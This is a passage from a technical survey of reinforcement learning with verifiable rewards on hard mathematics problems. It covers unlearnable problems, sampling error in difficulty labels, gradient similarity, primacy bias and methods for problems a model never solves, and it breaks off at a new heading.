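| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, levels 1 to 4 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
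| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3 to 5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 problems | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the remaining 9% to 22% of hard problems got different labels in different runs. Among the hard problems that earned rewards and got the same label in every run, about half were labelled unlearnable.

### Remedies that failed

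Chen and colleagues tested whether a shortage of successes explained the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. Zero-variance groups were not the cause, because their training already dropped such groups and drew other problems instead, as DAPO does. To even out the number of successes, they sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept eight, always one correct and seven wrong. When no new rollout was correct, they replayed a correct one from an earlier step. The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, since this rule limited them to one success per group, but they still improved faster than the unlearnable ones.

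They also trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 attempts per problem. For a problem with a pass rate of 5%, a group of 64 contains at least one success 96% of the time, compared with 34% for a group of eight. The average reward still hardly rose.

Supervised training doesn't depend on the model finding the answer, so it should have avoided the shortage. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 800 correct solutions by a larger model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems. The smaller model improved on the learnable and easy problems in this set but not on the unlearnable ones. It would presumably have memorised those solutions too with enough repetition, so the result depends partly on how long the training lasted.

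GRPO's clip and penalty, which keep its steps small, do not appear to be why the unlearnable problems went unlearned. They could have wiped out the effect of a success if correct rollouts on these problems had been very improbable to begin with. But the untrained model assigned those rollouts about the same probability as correct rollouts on other problems, and the clip affected all the groups about equally. Loosening the clip or removing the penalty made no difference. Chen and colleagues also found no sign that updates from wrong rollouts were cancelling those from correct ones.

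Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made little progress on the hardest MATH problems even when trained only on them.

### Gradient similarity

The gradient of a rollout is the direction in which changing the model's weights makes that rollout more likely. Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of different problems by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If two problems have similar gradients, an update on one also helps with the other. This matters because Decugis and colleagues' results suggest that most improvement on a problem comes from training on other problems.

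For each group, they took 100 problems, sampled 1,000 rollouts per problem from the untrained model, and averaged the gradients of the correct rollouts. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gradients of easy problems were very similar to each other, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The gradients of unlearnable problems were much less similar to those of easy problems, those of learnable problems, or each other.

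Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's internal features for these problems are so poorly connected to the ones it uses elsewhere that what it learns on other problems doesn't carry over to them.

The results of training on similar problems fit this reading. One unlearnable problem asks for the positive integer x that satisfies x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379². The left side is the square of x² + 3x + 1, so x² + 3x = 378 and x = 18. GPT-5 wrote five variations, including one that replaces 379 with 991 and has the answer 30. The trick is the same, but the average gradient similarity between the original and its variations was only 0.30. Across the unlearnable problems, the model learned many of the variations, and learned simpler subproblems even better, but improved little on the originals. Training on the other problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later didn't help either.

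Part of the explanation may be that the model sometimes reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5, the reasoning on unlearnable problems scored lowest, and the gap between it and the reasoning on learnable problems widened during training. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a solid but described a flat square, and still got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding accidental successes like this one teaches the model little it can reuse.

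Chen and colleagues suggest that the remedy is mid-training, which continues a model's pretraining on selected data before reinforcement learning. Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B with 20 billion tokens of mid-training had higher gradient similarity between hard problems and the rest, but they did not test whether the hard problems then became learnable.

### Slow improvement in new training runs

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, took the problem lists that Chen and colleagues had published for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and trained five new copies of it. In their main run, the average reward on the 156 unlearnable problems rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for the learnable problems and 38.0 for the easy ones. The reward on the unlearnable problems rose in all five runs. Since the labels came from the earlier runs and the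 rewards from new ones, lucky or unlucky samples in the original experiment can't explain the gap.

As a check, they sampled 256 rollouts per problem before and after training. The pass rate on the unlearnable problems rose by 12 to 13 points, about three times what the five-run average slope would give over 120 steps. The slope would understate the gain if much of it came in the first few steps. A rise of 12 points also means the average pass rate ended above the 10% limit that defines an unlearnable problem.

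The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Chakma and colleagues planned 12 passes through about a thousand problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues' scripts allow 50 passes and 5,120 tokens per answer, and they applied the label only once accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy on a problem could rise slowly during a short run and then stall in a longer one. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, accuracy rose sharply on some problems they had labelled unlearnable but fell on held-out problems.

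Some of the slowness comes from zero-variance groups. They made up 68% of the groups for unlearnable problems, 53% for learnable ones and 21% for easy ones. An unlearnable problem therefore got about two-thirds as many useful (nonzero-variance) groups as a learnable one, but improved only a third as fast. Of the 156 unlearnable problems, 35 improved slowly despite having at least as many useful groups as the average learnable problem.

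GRPO's division by the standard deviation made updates on unlearnable problems 17% larger relative to those on easy problems, so it doesn't explain why the model failed to learn them. Chakma and colleagues couldn't check whether the successful rollouts contained poor reasoning, because they hadn't saved the rollouts' text.

### Sampling error and regression to the mean

A label based on a pass rate can be wrong in either direction when the sample is small. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, it will fail all of eight attempts about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the problem will look impossible. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 34% of the time. The measured pass rate is then at least 12.5%, above a 10% cutoff that the problem should fall below.

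Suppose a pool has 600 problems with a true pass rate of 2% and 400 with a true pass rate of 20%. A developer samples eight rollouts for each problem, keeps the problems where all eight fail, and then samples eight more for each of those without training the model in between.

| True pass rate | Problems | Score 0 of 8 | Of these, solved at least once in eight new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 510 | 76 |
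| 20% | 400 | 67 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 577 | 132 |

The selected problems scored 0% in the first round and will average about 4% in the second. The model will solve 23% of them for what looks like the first time, although it hasn't changed. This regression to the mean happens because a zero score reflects both a hard problem and some bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. Likewise, problems picked for a high score tend to score lower the second time.

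The label can be wrong even when it is based on many more rollouts. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (*Beyond Repeated Sampling*, 2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model solved about 19.5% of them in 128 new attempts.

When a model solves a problem it had always failed before, it is easy to mistake luck for new ability. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on AIME problems, with 128 attempts per problem each time and no training in between. In the second test, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first. Over 110 such comparisons, the average share of previously unsolved problems solved in the second test was 17.6%. Requiring two successes before counting a problem as newly solved lowered the rate to 5.8%, which is still too high to ignore.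 They point out that 128 failures in a row show only that the true pass rate is probably below 2.3%.

Researchers who select problems by their low scores therefore need to measure the untrained model on those problems again before they can claim that training helped. Otherwise they will count regression to the mean as learning.

Small samples also make it hard to tell sharpening from new coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) discusses problems that a model can solve within 256 attempts but that score zero in training groups of eight. A problem with a pass rate of 2%, for example, has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts and an 85% chance of none in eight. Progress on such a problem is sharpening, even though it looks like new coverage.

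### From 74 problems to 228

Chakma and colleagues tested how much the set of unlearnable problems depends on how it is chosen. They sampled 128 rollouts for each of their 1,023 problems and found 292 with a pass rate of at most 10%. They then removed the problems that were never rewarded from these 292 in several ways.

| A problem is removed if it had | Problems left |
|---|---|
| No reward in at least one of the five runs (the rule Chen and colleagues used with three runs) | 74 |
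| No reward in one particular run | 145 to 150 |
| No success in the 128 rollouts | 181 |
| No reward in any of the five runs | 228 |

The size of the set varies by a factor of three with the choice of rule but hardly at all with the choice of run. A problem with a steady pass rate of 1% shows why the rule matters. In these runs, each problem came up about 6.7 times with eight rollouts each time, or about 53 rollouts per run. The chance that all of them fail is 58%. The problem has only a 1% chance of earning a reward in all five runs, as the strictest rule requires, but a 93% chance of earning one in at least one run, which is enough for the loosest rule.

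Requiring all runs to agree also removes problems near the upper limit. A problem that the trained model solves 8% of the time belongs in the set, but the model has only a 75% chance of solving it three or fewer times in 32 rollouts. The chance of this happening in every run is 42% with three runs and 24% with five. Adding runs therefore shrinks the set from both ends without making it more accurate.

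The strictest rule discarded any problem on which the model earned no reward in at least one run, 218 in total. In the 128-rollout evaluation, the model solved 116 of them at least once. Many problems that seemed to offer no reward to learn from were therefore solvable, but rarely solved.

Sampling error alone accounts for about four-fifths of this disagreement between runs. Chakma and colleagues measured how well two sets of problems agree with the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The agreement was 0.80 when they labelled the problems twice from the same model, with 32 rollouts each time, and 0.75 when they labelled them from two separately trained models.

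### How many rollouts a stable label needs

They then calculated how agreement should depend on the number of rollouts. If a problem has probability q of being labelled "hard" in one measurement, it has probability q² of being labelled hard in both of two independent measurements and 2q − q² of being labelled hard in at least one. The expected agreement is the sum of q² over all problems divided by the sum of 2q − q².

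For a problem with a true pass rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, q is 0.66 with eight rollouts and 0.99 with 128. If every problem were like this one, two measurements would agree half the time with eight rollouts and 98% of the time with 128. Real pools also contain problems very close to the limit, which even 128 rollouts often label wrongly. Chakma and colleagues estimated the mix of true pass rates in their pool from the 128-rollout measurement and corrected for its sampling error.

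| Rollouts per problem | Expected agreement between two measurements |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 |

To test the method, they predicted 0.81 for 40 rollouts and 0.84 for 64 before collecting the data, then measured 0.85 and 0.87. The recipes for released models that relied on such counts used between 5 and 16 rollouts per problem from each model, except for P1-VL, which used 72. With so few rollouts, two teams that repeated the same measurement would probably end up with noticeably different training sets.

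With few rollouts, adding more doesn't always improve agreement, because the number of successes must be whole. A 10% limit allows one success in ten rollouts and still only one in 19, which lowers the effective limit to about 5% and the expected agreement from 0.74 to 0.72. Agreement also depends on how the rollouts are used. Labelling once from all 128 gave 0.88, while splitting them into four batches of 32 and requiring a problem to get the label in every batch gave 0.79.

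A developer can also save rollouts by varying the number per problem. Chakma and colleagues sampled between 8 and 64 per problem, stopping once a statistical test showed which side of the limit the problem was on. This used an average of 20 rollouts per problem instead of 32, and the share of labels that disagreed with those from a much larger sample fell from 6.7% to 4.9%.

The number of rollouts needed depends on the problems and the model. On four benchmarks, *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) reports that 19% of the problems with no success in eight rollouts got one by the sixteenth, but only 0.4% got their first between the sixteenth and the twenty-fourth, and none after that. Sixteen rollouts were enough there, perhaps because those benchmarks had few problems with very low pass rates. The test also measured only whether the model ever succeeds, which is simpler to determine than whether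 its pass rate is below 10%.

Extra rollouts can't correct an error whose cause affects every rollout, such as a token limit that is too low. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Chakma and colleagues' much smaller model writes short answers, and raising its limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens changed the set of hard problems no more than repeating the measurement did.

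### Comparing gradients from equal numbers of rollouts

The evidence on gradient similarity has a sampling problem too. The gradient of a single rollout is noisy, and averaging over many rollouts removes most of the noise. Hard problems have fewer correct rollouts to average, so their averaged gradients are noisier. Because the noise in one problem's gradient is independent of the noise in another's, it makes the two gradients look less similar.

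In Chakma and colleagues' sample of 200 rollouts per problem, the typical unlearnable problem had 8 correct rollouts and the typical easy one had 65. For the same easy problems and the same model, the average similarity between problems rose from 0.06 with four correct rollouts per problem to 0.14 with eleven and 0.33 with all of them, typically 64.

With all the correct rollouts, the easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to each other as the unlearnable ones. With eleven correct rollouts per problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% interval 1.26 to 1.88), so the difference is real but smaller than it first looked. This comparison is not quite fair to the original claim, because only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had eleven correct rollouts, and these were the easier ones. The ratio was 1.43 after excluding the 11 of those 28 problems that had starting pass rates above 10%.

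Chen and colleagues sampled five times as many rollouts per problem, so noise probably distorted their result less, but the imbalance remained. With 1,000 rollouts, a problem with a 5% pass rate gives about 50 correct ones, compared with about 500 for a problem with a 50% pass rate.

Even a real difference in gradients doesn't have to mean that the model represents the problems badly. Accidental successes could produce the same pattern, because correct answers reached through unrelated mistakes would also have gradients with little in common.

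### Whether the noise affects training

Chakma and colleagues also tested whether an unreliable label makes training worse. They built one training set without the problems that all five runs had flagged as hard (21% of the total) and another without those that at least one run had flagged (40%). They built two more by removing the same numbers of problems at random. They then trained five models on each set and tested them on 500 and on 2,000 held-out problems.

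| Training set | Expected share of useful groups lost | Accuracy, 500 problems | Accuracy, 2,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 0% | 31.4% | 45.1% |
| Without those flagged by all five runs | 5% | 31.2% | 45.0% |
| Without 21% at random | 22% | 31.2% | 44.7% |
| Without those flagged by any run | 28% | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Without 40% at random | 40% | 30.8% | 44.5% |

The two difficulty filters removed very different numbers of problems, yet the models' accuracy differed by at most a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from chance in this experiment. Removing 40% of the problems at random lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on both tests, whereas removing the 40% that at least one run had flagged lowered it by less than 0.1 points on the larger test. For this small model, then, the choice of which hard problems to drop hardly mattered, because most of them rarely produced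 a useful group. Both tests measured ordinary accuracy, so the filters could still have changed coverage.

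## Training only on hard problems and forgetting easy ones

In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of one model on hard problems, easy problems or the full set, and measured each copy's coverage (pass@128) before and after training. The copy trained on hard problems kept the most coverage, but with longer training it began to fail problems it used to solve.

### Primacy bias and lazy training

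Primacy bias is a learner's tendency to rely too heavily on its earliest experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it in agents that learn a task from scratch. Training an agent too much on its first few interactions could permanently damage its later learning. The agent still collected data good enough to learn from, but it could no longer use it.

Nguyen and colleagues treat pretraining as a language model's early experience. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning relies on the features the model already has, so it improves performance on the problems those features suit and barely changes it on the rest.

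They connect this to lazy training, in which a network's weights move so little that its outputs change almost in proportion to the change in the weights. For example, a model with a single weight w and output w² has an output of 9 and a slope of 6 at w = 3. If training moves w to 3.01, the straight-line estimate is 9.06 and the true output is 9.0601. If training moves w to 5, the estimate is 21 and the true output is 25. The first case resembles lazy training because the starting slope predicts the result almost exactly. A lazily trained network adjusts how much it uses its existing features but doesn't build new ones.

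If training is lazy, the gradients at the start determine which problems the model will learn quickly. It learns fastest where examples with the same correct answer already have similar gradients. Chen and colleagues found that unlearnable problems have gradients unlike those of other problems, as this theory would predict.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Researchers usually can't control what a language model saw in pretraining, so Nguyen and colleagues first used a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They made some digits rarer than others in pretraining to stand in for hard problems. The i-th most common digit appeared in proportion to 1/i^β. With β = 1.2, the value in their main comparison, the most common digit made up 41% of the images and the rarest less than 3%.

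They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise. One training set consisted mostly of common digits, another mostly of rare ones, and a third had equal numbers of each.

Training on common digits or on the even mix reduced the pretrained network's coverage. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but it fell later as the network got steadily worse at the common digits. Coverage did not shrink in a network that started from random weights.

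The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits, and the fewer of its weights changed during reinforcement learning.

Coverage means something different in this experiment than in mathematics, because it partly measures how widely the network spreads its guesses. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits has a 97% chance of getting an image right at least once in 32 tries, without recognising anything. The experiment is more convincing evidence that training on rare cases can make a network forget common ones.

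### How far reinforcement learning moves a language model

To see whether language models also train lazily, Nguyen and colleagues compared each of six publicly released models with a straight-line estimate based on its starting model. The KL divergence in the table measures the distance between the trained model and the estimate, so a value near zero means the estimate predicts the trained model well.

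| Starting model | Trained model | Training | KL divergence | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |
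| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 0.04 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO, mathematics | 0.05 | 79.3% |

The divergence was at least 100 times smaller after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The models' internal activity also changed less.

This shows that these reinforcement learning runs stayed close to their starting points, but not why. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, as w² does between 3 and 3.01. Supervised training may have had to change the models more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, learned to imitate the long solutions of a much larger model. A fairer test would compare supervised and reinforcement learning runs that moved the weights equally far.

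### Training on hard, easy and all problems

For the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They used 16 rollouts per problem and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the trained model, dropped every problem with no correct answer, and sorted the rest into groups by pass rate. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each group.

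The difficulty labels therefore come from the model after training. A problem whose pass rate rose from 5% to 90% would count as easier than one that stayed at 20%. The hard group is thus more like Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems than like the hardest tenth that Pikus and colleagues selected, and a developer would need to do a full training run before building it. Slow progress on these problems is also less surprising, because an earlier run had already failed to raise their pass rates very far.

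Dropping the problems with no correct answer in 64 attempts removed many of the hardest ones. If the trained model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing every attempt. The results therefore apply only to problems that the model solves at least occasionally after ordinary training.

The table gives pass@128 on three mathematics benchmarks. The Qwen runs lasted 512 steps. The rows for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct come from a smaller check with the same training set-up.

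| Model and training set | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama, before training | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard only | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

In all six comparisons, training only on hard problems gave better coverage than training on all problems, by 1.3 to 4.2 points for Qwen and by up to 7.4 points for Llama.

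Hard-only training, though, left Qwen's coverage close to the untrained model's. Coverage rose by 1.1 points on OlympiadBench and 0.2 on MATH500 (about one problem in 500), and fell by 0.9 on MinervaMath. For Llama, it fell on two of the three tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting only once, so gains of about a point could be due to chance. Their evidence that hard-only training loses less coverage than ordinary training is much stronger than their evidence that it adds any.

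Hard-only training may have preserved coverage partly by changing the model less. The reward barely rose during these runs, and a model that learned nothing would keep the coverage it started with. Nguyen and colleagues also found that harder problems produce smaller gradients, which they take as a sign that easy problems dominate mixed training.

GRPO would produce that difference even in a model with no primacy bias. With 16 rollouts, a problem with a 2% pass rate gives a group with both correct and incorrect answers only 28% of the time. A shortage of correct answers doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems lagged even when every group contained a correct answer.

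Part of a gain in pass@128 could also come from lucky answers, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't check for. Their use of pass@128 helps explain why training on hard problems looks better in their results than in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, which measured ordinary accuracy. Because other runs raise accuracy but lower pass@128, a run that barely changes the model compares badly on accuracy and well on pass@128.

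The starting model may also matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at several points during pretraining, both directly and after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning widened the range of answers the model gave when applied directly, and sharpening appeared only when supervised fine-tuning came first. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so that stage, rather than pretraining, may have caused some of their lost coverage.

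### Longer training on hard problems

When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 steps to 2,048, pass@128 over the whole test set and average accuracy on MATH500 both fell. They had expected longer training to help by giving the model time to build new features. The straight-line estimate also began to lose accuracy, so the model had begun to move away from its starting point.

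On the test problems that the starting model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily throughout the hard-only run, but training on the full set produced no such gain. The model trained only on hard problems was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve others.

Some of the apparent gain is regression to the mean, since even an unchanged model solves some previously unsolved problems on a second test. But this effect would raise the score by about the same amount at every checkpoint, so it can't explain why the score keeps rising with training or why it is higher than in the run on the full set.

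Whether gaining hard problems is worth losing easy ones depends on how much the model could solve at the start. Suppose long training on hard problems lets a model solve 10% of the problems it never solved before, but makes it lose the ability to solve 5% of those it could. These rates are hypothetical, but the starting coverage on the two benchmarks comes from Qwen.

| Test | Coverage before | Gained | Lost | Net change |
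|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.3% | +0.6 | −4.7 | −4.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 68.8% | +3.1 | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| An unfamiliar task | 20.0% | +8.0 | −1.0 | +7.0 |

The same training would look harmful on the first test, neutral on the second and very successful on the third. Nguyen and colleagues use this to explain why some researchers find that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities and others find that it narrows them. In mathematics, which a model has already seen a lot of, forgetting outweighs the gains, but on unfamiliar tasks there is little to forget.

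The results after 512 steps only partly fit this account. OlympiadBench gained more coverage than MATH500, as the account predicts, but MinervaMath lost coverage even though it had the most unsolved problems.

### The Matthew Effect

A model's average test score can also hide which problems it is getting better at. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) breaks down the results of a training run on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The run trained the 7-billion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning on math problems, and the model's average score on the 30 AIME 2025 problems rose.

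Noukhovitch labelled a problem hard if the starting model had failed it in all 32 attempts, and divided the others evenly into medium and easy. Before training, the average pass rate was 3.8% on the medium problems and 22.7% on the easy ones. Most of the improvement came from the easiest problems, which the model went from solving sometimes to solving most of the time. After training, it still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts.

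Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have much receive more. Setlur and Kumar had earlier described a "rich-gets-richer" effect in reinforcement learning on language models. They found that rewarding intermediate steps as well as final answers let a model solve many problems that it had failed in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) adds that learning to solve some problems made correct answers to others less likely. The problems the model learned at the expense of others were mostly those it could already solve often.

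The AIME problems weren't in the training set, so the Olmo result concerns how well learning carries over to new problems. The model also hadn't been through supervised fine-tuning. Even if Bansal and colleagues are right that skipping that stage prevents sharpening, doing so didn't make the hard problems solvable in this run.

Part of the pattern would appear even if training helped every problem equally. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1−p). In Bae and colleagues' analysis, the best model under a drift penalty multiplies these odds by the same number for every problem. The table shows what multiplying the odds by ten would do to the Olmo problems, assuming a typical hard problem started with a 0.1% chance of success.

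| Group | Pass rate before | After a tenfold rise in odds | Chance of failing all 32 attempts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22.7% | 75% | Almost 0% |
| Medium | 3.8% | 28% | Almost 0% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1.0% | 73% |

The easy problems gain 52 points and the hard ones less than one, and most of the hard ones still look unsolved after 32 attempts. Researchers would need several hundred attempts per problem at each checkpoint to tell whether training is failing to improve the model on hard problems or has not yet raised its success rates enough to detect.

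The model also learns less from each visit to a hard problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that the pass rate on a training problem rose by 16 to 18 points by the next visit if the model had solved it between one and six times in eight, but by only 2 to 5 points if it had solved it less or more often than that. Over repeated visits, the gap in pass rates widens between problems that start in the middle and those that start at zero.

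Noukhovitch proposes a training method called Never Give Up to help models learn hard problems, and applies it to mathematics and code. Noukhovitch also regards the Matthew Effect as a kind of primacy bias, with reservations.

### Putting easy problems back in

Training on all the problems reduced coverage in Nguyen and colleagues' runs, and long training on only hard problems made the model forget easier ones. A mixture of mostly hard problems with a few easy ones might avoid both. Nemotron-Cascade's developers did something similar when they put back 1% of the easy problems they had dropped. But neither the primacy-bias experiments nor the Olmo run varied the share of easy problems to find out how many a model needs.

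Under GRPO, the best easy problems to return to training are probably those the model almost always solves. A problem it gets right in all 16 rollouts takes up compute but doesn't compete with the hard problems. If the model begins to forget and gets one of the 16 wrong, the problem starts to influence training, with a weight of −3.87 on the failure and +0.26 on each success. A problem the model solves half the time strongly influences training at every step, and many such problems would bring back the mixed training that reduced coverage.

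A drift penalty might also limit forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues didn't use one, so their results may overstate how much a model forgets when trained with one. But a penalty strong enough to preserve performance on easy problems might keep the model from changing enough to solve new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether easy problems help a model learn hard ones. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* warns that mixing in easy problems can be harmful. In experiments on a single graph-search task, Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding easier versions let a model learn a hard version on which it had never earned a reward. Easy problems may teach a step the hard task needs if they are versions of the same task, but unrelated ones can at most preserve what the model already knows.

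An experiment could separate these effects by giving every run the same number of rollouts on hard problems and varying the number of related and unrelated easy problems. Pass@1 and pass@128 would need separate averages for the problems the starting model could solve and those it couldn't, because a single average would hide gains on one group that were offset by losses on the other.

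## Problems the model never solves

A difficulty filter taken to its limit keeps only the problems that the model fails in every attempt. GRPO learns nothing from them because every group has zero reward variance, and sampling until a rollout succeeds by chance takes too long. If the true pass rate on a problem is one in a thousand, a group of eight rollouts contains a success 0.8% of the time. The problem would have to come up 87 times to have an even chance of producing one, and most training runs visit each problem only a few times. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to get the first success.

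### A graph search with no rewards

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that needs no outside knowledge. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outwards from a centre, and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. On graphs with ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward, and training it with Dr. GRPO changed nothing. They then tried three methods designed for scarce rewards:

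- **VinePPO** gives credit to each step of a solution. It has the model finish the solution several times from before the step and from after it, and the credit is the change in the success rate. If no continuation ever succeeds, both rates are zero and so is the credit.
- **Progress Rewards** works in a similar way, but a different model finishes the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh used helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs, and at least half of the steps then received some credit. The model still learned nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model in training.
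- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should make the attempts more varied. Its weights on wrong answers become very large when nearly every attempt fails, and the answers again degenerated. A stronger drift penalty prevented that, but the model still solved nothing.

All of these methods worked on graphs with three branches of three points, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, but none could raise a pass rate that started at zero.

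Prakash and Buvanesh got a model to start learning by changing its training data. They kept Dr. GRPO and replaced half of the training problems with problems on smaller graphs. The result depended on which smaller graphs they used.

| Graphs mixed with the ten-by-ten ones | Did the model learn the ten-by-ten graphs? |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | Yes |
| Two branches of five points | No. It often tried two branches and then answered |
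| Five branches of two points | No. It looked the answer up in the list and never backtracked |
| All three, in equal shares | Yes |

On the five-by-five graphs, the model has to follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next one. The same procedure solves a ten-by-ten graph, so a rollout on the larger graph eventually succeeds and GRPO can reinforce it. One of the helper models, trained only on five-by-five graphs, solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, which supports this explanation.

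The approach suits tasks that come in different sizes, but it is much harder to define a smaller version of an olympiad problem. Including every available difficulty avoids having to choose one, but the model must still be able to solve some of the easier versions. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their findings extend to mathematics or code.

### Partial credit and sudden learning

VinePPO can assign credit only if some rollout succeeds. In programming, a failed attempt can still get partial credit, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe* to train a model on puzzles it had never solved.

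The puzzles are based on Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. Sun and colleagues invented a text format for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In their main set, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

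With an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the model made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues therefore started with this partial credit and then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, less than 1% of programs passed every test. The rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved essentially all of the 100 held-out puzzles.

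They call this grokking, meaning sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress, and interpret the jump as the model discovering the key strategy. GRPO could produce the same curve without a sudden discovery. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a pass rate of 0.5% gives about four successes per step to learn from. Under Rad and colleagues' equation for the speed of learning, a pass rate takes 1.7 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 1% as from 1% to 90%, and the early rise would look flat on a chart.

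Whatever the cause of the jump, the gain in coverage is far too large to be regression to the mean.

The puzzles differ from ordinary training problems in ways that make this easier. One template generates all of them, so one strategy solves the whole family, and each of the 742 training puzzles helps the model learn it. Competition mathematics problems often need different ideas from one another, and a wrong answer earns no partial credit for being close. In a second set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, the skills carried over to harder versions and to new combinations of familiar features, but mostly not to versions that needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mainly improved skills the model already had when the tasks were easier or the training set-up was weaker.

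In mathematics, a second language model can judge the steps of a solution and give partial credit. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this on 1,758 MATH problems that a model had solved at most three times in eight attempts, including 823 it had never solved. The judge scored the steps without seeing the answer key. Training with the judge's scores worked less well than training with the key, although the two had worked equally well on the full problem set. The model had solved more than half of the 1,758 problems at least once, so the result does not isolate problems it never solved.

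### Starting from part of a human solution

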